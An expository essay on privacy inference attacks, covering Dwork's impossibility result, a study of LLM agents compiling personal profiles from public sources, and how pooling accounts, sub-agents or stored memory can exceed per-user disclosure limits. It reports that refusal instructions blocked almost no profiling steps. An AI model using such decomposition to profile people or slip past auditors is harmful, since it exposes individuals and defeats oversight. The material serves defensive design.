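In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork (2006) showed in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this standard. In her example, a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, and a woman named Terry Gross considers her height private. Someone who has heard that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can work out her height once he sees the published average. This works even if Gross isn't in the database, so deleting her record wouldn't protect her.

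The general proof constructs such a remark for any useful release. A simple case shows how:

1. A useful release must tell the inquirer something he couldn't have predicted. Suppose the HR company will announce whether average pay rose this year, and he considers either answer equally likely.
2. Someone who knows the data gives him a clue: "Dana is leaving if average pay rose, and staying if it didn't."
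3. If he had no other reason to think that Dana was leaving or staying, the clue leaves him at 50%.
4. The company announces that average pay rose, and he knows that Dana is leaving.

The clue works like an encrypted message whose key can be derived from the release. Adding noise to the release doesn't prevent this in general, because Dwork uses a tool called a fuzzy extractor to recover the same key from slightly different versions of the answers. Ordinary encryption avoids the problem because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, but with a database, the user who should learn from the release and the adversary who shouldn't are the same person.

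Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, accept that this adversary is "arguably contrived" and that the result is no reason to abandon disclosure control. They attribute the obstacle to "usefulness itself", since a release that contained no information would be safe. Differential privacy offers a weaker guarantee, which limits only what a person's own record adds. It wouldn't stop someone from working out Gross's height, but it would ensure that contributing her own measurement added little risk.

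Remarks like the one about Gross are rare, but ordinary public facts can have the same effect. The more of these facts an inquirer knows, the less an auditor can protect.

### What agents assemble from public sources

An agent can collect such facts cheaply. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one that starts with a person's name and employer or university. It searches the web, scores each result for relevance, novelty and likely value, and reads the promising pages. It then adds, corrects or deletes facts in a profile, combines several sources to draw conclusions, and plans its next searches to fill gaps in the profile.

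They tested it on 30 first authors from a computer science conference, who had agreed to take part, and checked every fact by hand:

| Investigator | Facts per person | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| Human experts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

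With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 89 correct facts per person, almost six times as many as the experts, for less than $3. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably find more. But academics publish a lot about themselves, and Chen and colleagues treat the results as roughly an upper bound. The totals also count an award or a publication the same as a home address, and they combine facts stated outright with conclusions drawn from several sources. They are a better measure of how much background an inquirer can acquire than of how often aggregation exposes a secret.

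In a second study, 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations checked their own profiles. The agent, running GPT-4.1, found an average of 67.8 facts per person in about six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% of them. In one clear example of aggregation, the agent followed a link from a volunteer's homepage to a social media account about hobbies. Weekday posts came from cafés near the person's workplace in one city, weekend posts came from another city, and both included reviews of expensive restaurants. The agent worked out the weekly commute, the location of the family home and an estimate of the person's disposable income. The volunteer confirmed these conclusions, none of which appeared in any single source.

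Safeguards applied to one step at a time did almost nothing to stop the profiling. When the researchers added an instruction to refuse privacy-related tasks, the models still scored search results, extracted text and updated records. The highest rate of blocked steps was 6.88%, for GPT-4o at the stage that draws conclusions, and nearly every other rate was zero. Each step looks like routine text processing. Removing the sources was more effective. The researchers helped volunteers request erasure, and publishers took down the original pages and later copies.

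A separate survey of 60 people suggests why owners find it hard to set rules for such data. Respondents considered conclusions drawn from combined sources more invasive than single facts, but they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all.

### Searching for inferences before release

The same kind of search can help the owner. In 2007, Staddon, Golle and Zimny, in *Web-Based Inference Detection*, proposed using the web as a stand-in for what an inquirer might know. Let C be the documents that an owner plans to release, R the public documents, and K(X) everything that someone can deduce from a collection X. The owner needs to examine

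K(C ∪ R) − (K(C) ∪ K(R))

which is what someone can deduce from both collections together but from neither alone. Their example is a biography from which the FBI had removed the subject's name. It still contained words such as "Saudi", "magnate" and "half-brother", and a search for those three returned pages about the Bin Laden family. The subject was Osama bin Laden.

Nobody can compute K exactly, so their program approximates the difference. It picks out words that are frequent in the document but rare in general English, searches the web for combinations of them, and looks in the results for words the owner considers sensitive. A person then reviews the combinations it flags.

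Staddon and colleagues tried this on Wikipedia biographies of 234 Californians and 106 residents of Illinois, with the names removed and Wikipedia excluded from the search results. Ten or fewer keywords were enough to identify almost everyone. These people were well known enough to have biographies, so private individuals would have been harder to find.

They also tested whether pairs of medical words led to a sensitive topic. Of 435 pairs drawn from Wikipedia's page on sexually transmitted diseases, 306 led to a web page that mentioned such a disease. So did 108 of 435 pairs drawn from a general list of medical terms, which means a reviewer would have to dismiss many false alarms. But the method also found specific links. For example, it found that the drugs naltrexone and acamprosate together suggest treatment for alcoholism.

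The program examined at most three results per search and only the first 5,000 lines of each page, and the researchers said it almost certainly missed some inferences. A modern agent could read far more and follow up on what it found. For example, before the HR assistant published an anonymous account of an employee's complaint, a second agent could try to identify the employee. If it succeeded, the company would know to change the text, but even if it failed, someone with different knowledge might still identify the employee. The searches could also leak information, since they would send distinctive details from the unreleased document to an outside search service.

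### Two accounts and a limit of 300 records

Staddon and colleagues needed more than the 1,000 searches a day that Google allowed each registered developer, so they used 17 registrations for their experiments. Nothing suggests ill intent, but their example shows how one inquirer can exceed a per-account limit by using several accounts.

The effect on secrecy is easy to calculate for the scheme from Ashby and colleagues that lets each user read only three of ten 100-record blocks, because any collection of more than 300 records is sensitive. Suppose two users each receive three blocks at random and share what they read:

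| Blocks in common | Records they hold together | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 29.2% |
| One | 500 | 52.5% |
| Two | 400 | 17.5% |
| All three | 300 | 0.8% |

Neither user breaks the rule, but together they exceed the limit in 119 cases out of 120. One person with four well-chosen accounts could read all 1,000 records.

The owner could give everyone the same three blocks, but then nobody could read the other 700 records. He could also reduce each user's allowance. To keep any two users within a combined total of 300 records, whichever ones they read, he would have to limit each user to 150, or to 30 if the same total had to hold for any ten users.

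Pooling also weakens the controls that still work under adaptive choice, because their guarantees cover only the history they record. If the manager asks for his two totals through different accounts, an auditor that tracks each account separately will release both. If each account has a differential privacy budget of 1, the two together have a budget of 2. A manager who starts out 50% sure of Dana's salary could then become 88% sure, compared with 73% under one budget.

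### Sub-agents and approved sources

An agent can divide its history while using only one account. In many systems, an orchestrating agent splits a task among sub-agents, each with its own context, and combines their results. A guard that checks each sub-agent separately can miss what they do together, just as an auditor that tracks each account separately can miss what several accounts learn together.

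Tallam gives the example of an analyst who asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. The orchestrator divides the job into searches of financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memos. A retrieval agent can open the deal room but not the committee's restricted workspace, and a synthesis agent writes the summary. Even if the retrieval agent is allowed to read each collection in the deal room, it might not be authorized to combine them for synthesis. The summary is a new item that permission to read its sources does not cover, and nobody has yet decided who may see it.

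Omissions can also mislead. If the system withholds a memo about a possible liability, the analyst may still be entitled to a partial summary, but the system should not present it as complete.

Tallam concludes that a system must let owners state which combinations each person may receive, and must enforce those rules before it returns the combined result. The system should also record which sources contributed, so that a reviewer can find every result that depended on an unauthorised source. These measures don't provide a way to recognise a dangerous combination that no rule mentions, and Tallam calls that problem unsolved in the general case.

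A system may also fail to apply the access limits on whoever is asking. Tallam reports that users of one company's AI platform were supposed to work within a particular workspace. When the software failed to link a session to its workspace, it gave the session wider access instead of stopping. A related interface reported success even when the link had failed. Nobody was attacking the platform, and engineers fixed both faults by making the request fail whenever the link did. Both cases come from one platform, so they don't show how common such faults are, but they would make a history kept for each workspace unreliable on any system that had them.

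### Memory carried between sessions

Stored memory lets an agent combine answers from different days. Suppose the HR assistant gets the payroll total for ten employees on Monday and saves it in a note. On Thursday, in a new session, it retrieves the note and asks for the total for the same ten plus Dana. Thursday's tool calls include only one payroll query, which is permitted and looks harmless unless the payroll tool's auditor has a record of Monday's query.

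Shah and Kathrotia propose keeping a record each time the software around a model moves information. They distinguish eight kinds of transfer, including reading a tool result, shortening a long context, writing to memory, merging memories and delegating to a sub-agent. For each transfer, the software records where the information came from, what it became, which labels and approvals applied, and which checks ran. Each record includes a hash of the previous one, which makes later changes detectable. An auditor could then trace the note the assistant used on Thursday back to Monday's payroll total.

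The records have to track information even when it is rewritten, because rewriting often removes restrictions. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which software for shortening contexts kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. In other tests, merging memories preserved a claim but lost the limits on its use in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. Storing a label with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

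They evaluated their design on 120 normal runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults, such as a reused approval, a lost restriction or a sub-agent with too many permissions:

| What the software recorded | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard event traces | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Transfers, with checks that need no model | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
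| Transfers, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

Removing the information about where each item came from reduced the share traced to the right step from 98.3% to 48.3%. Each record takes up only about 524 bytes, and the checks that need no model typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

The high detection rates are unsurprising, because the researchers injected kinds of fault that their records were designed to expose. The faults didn't adapt to the monitor, and none of the six kinds required it to recognise that permitted facts could be combined to reveal a secret. The test does show that a log of tool calls omits most of the evidence an auditor would need. A query auditor could use transfer records as its history, but it would still have to work out what Monday's and Thursday's totals reveal together.

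### Whose history to keep

A company that runs the agents itself can link their sub-agents, sessions and memories to the person who receives the results. Each sub-agent or new session should then draw on what remains of that person's disclosure budget instead of receiving a new one.

A log can't show that two managers compared answers over lunch, and even a detector that looks for cooperating users, like Yip and Levitt's, may miss it. The safest assumption is that everyone shares everything. The payroll tool would then keep one history for all managers, and its answers to one manager could force it to refuse questions that another needed answered.
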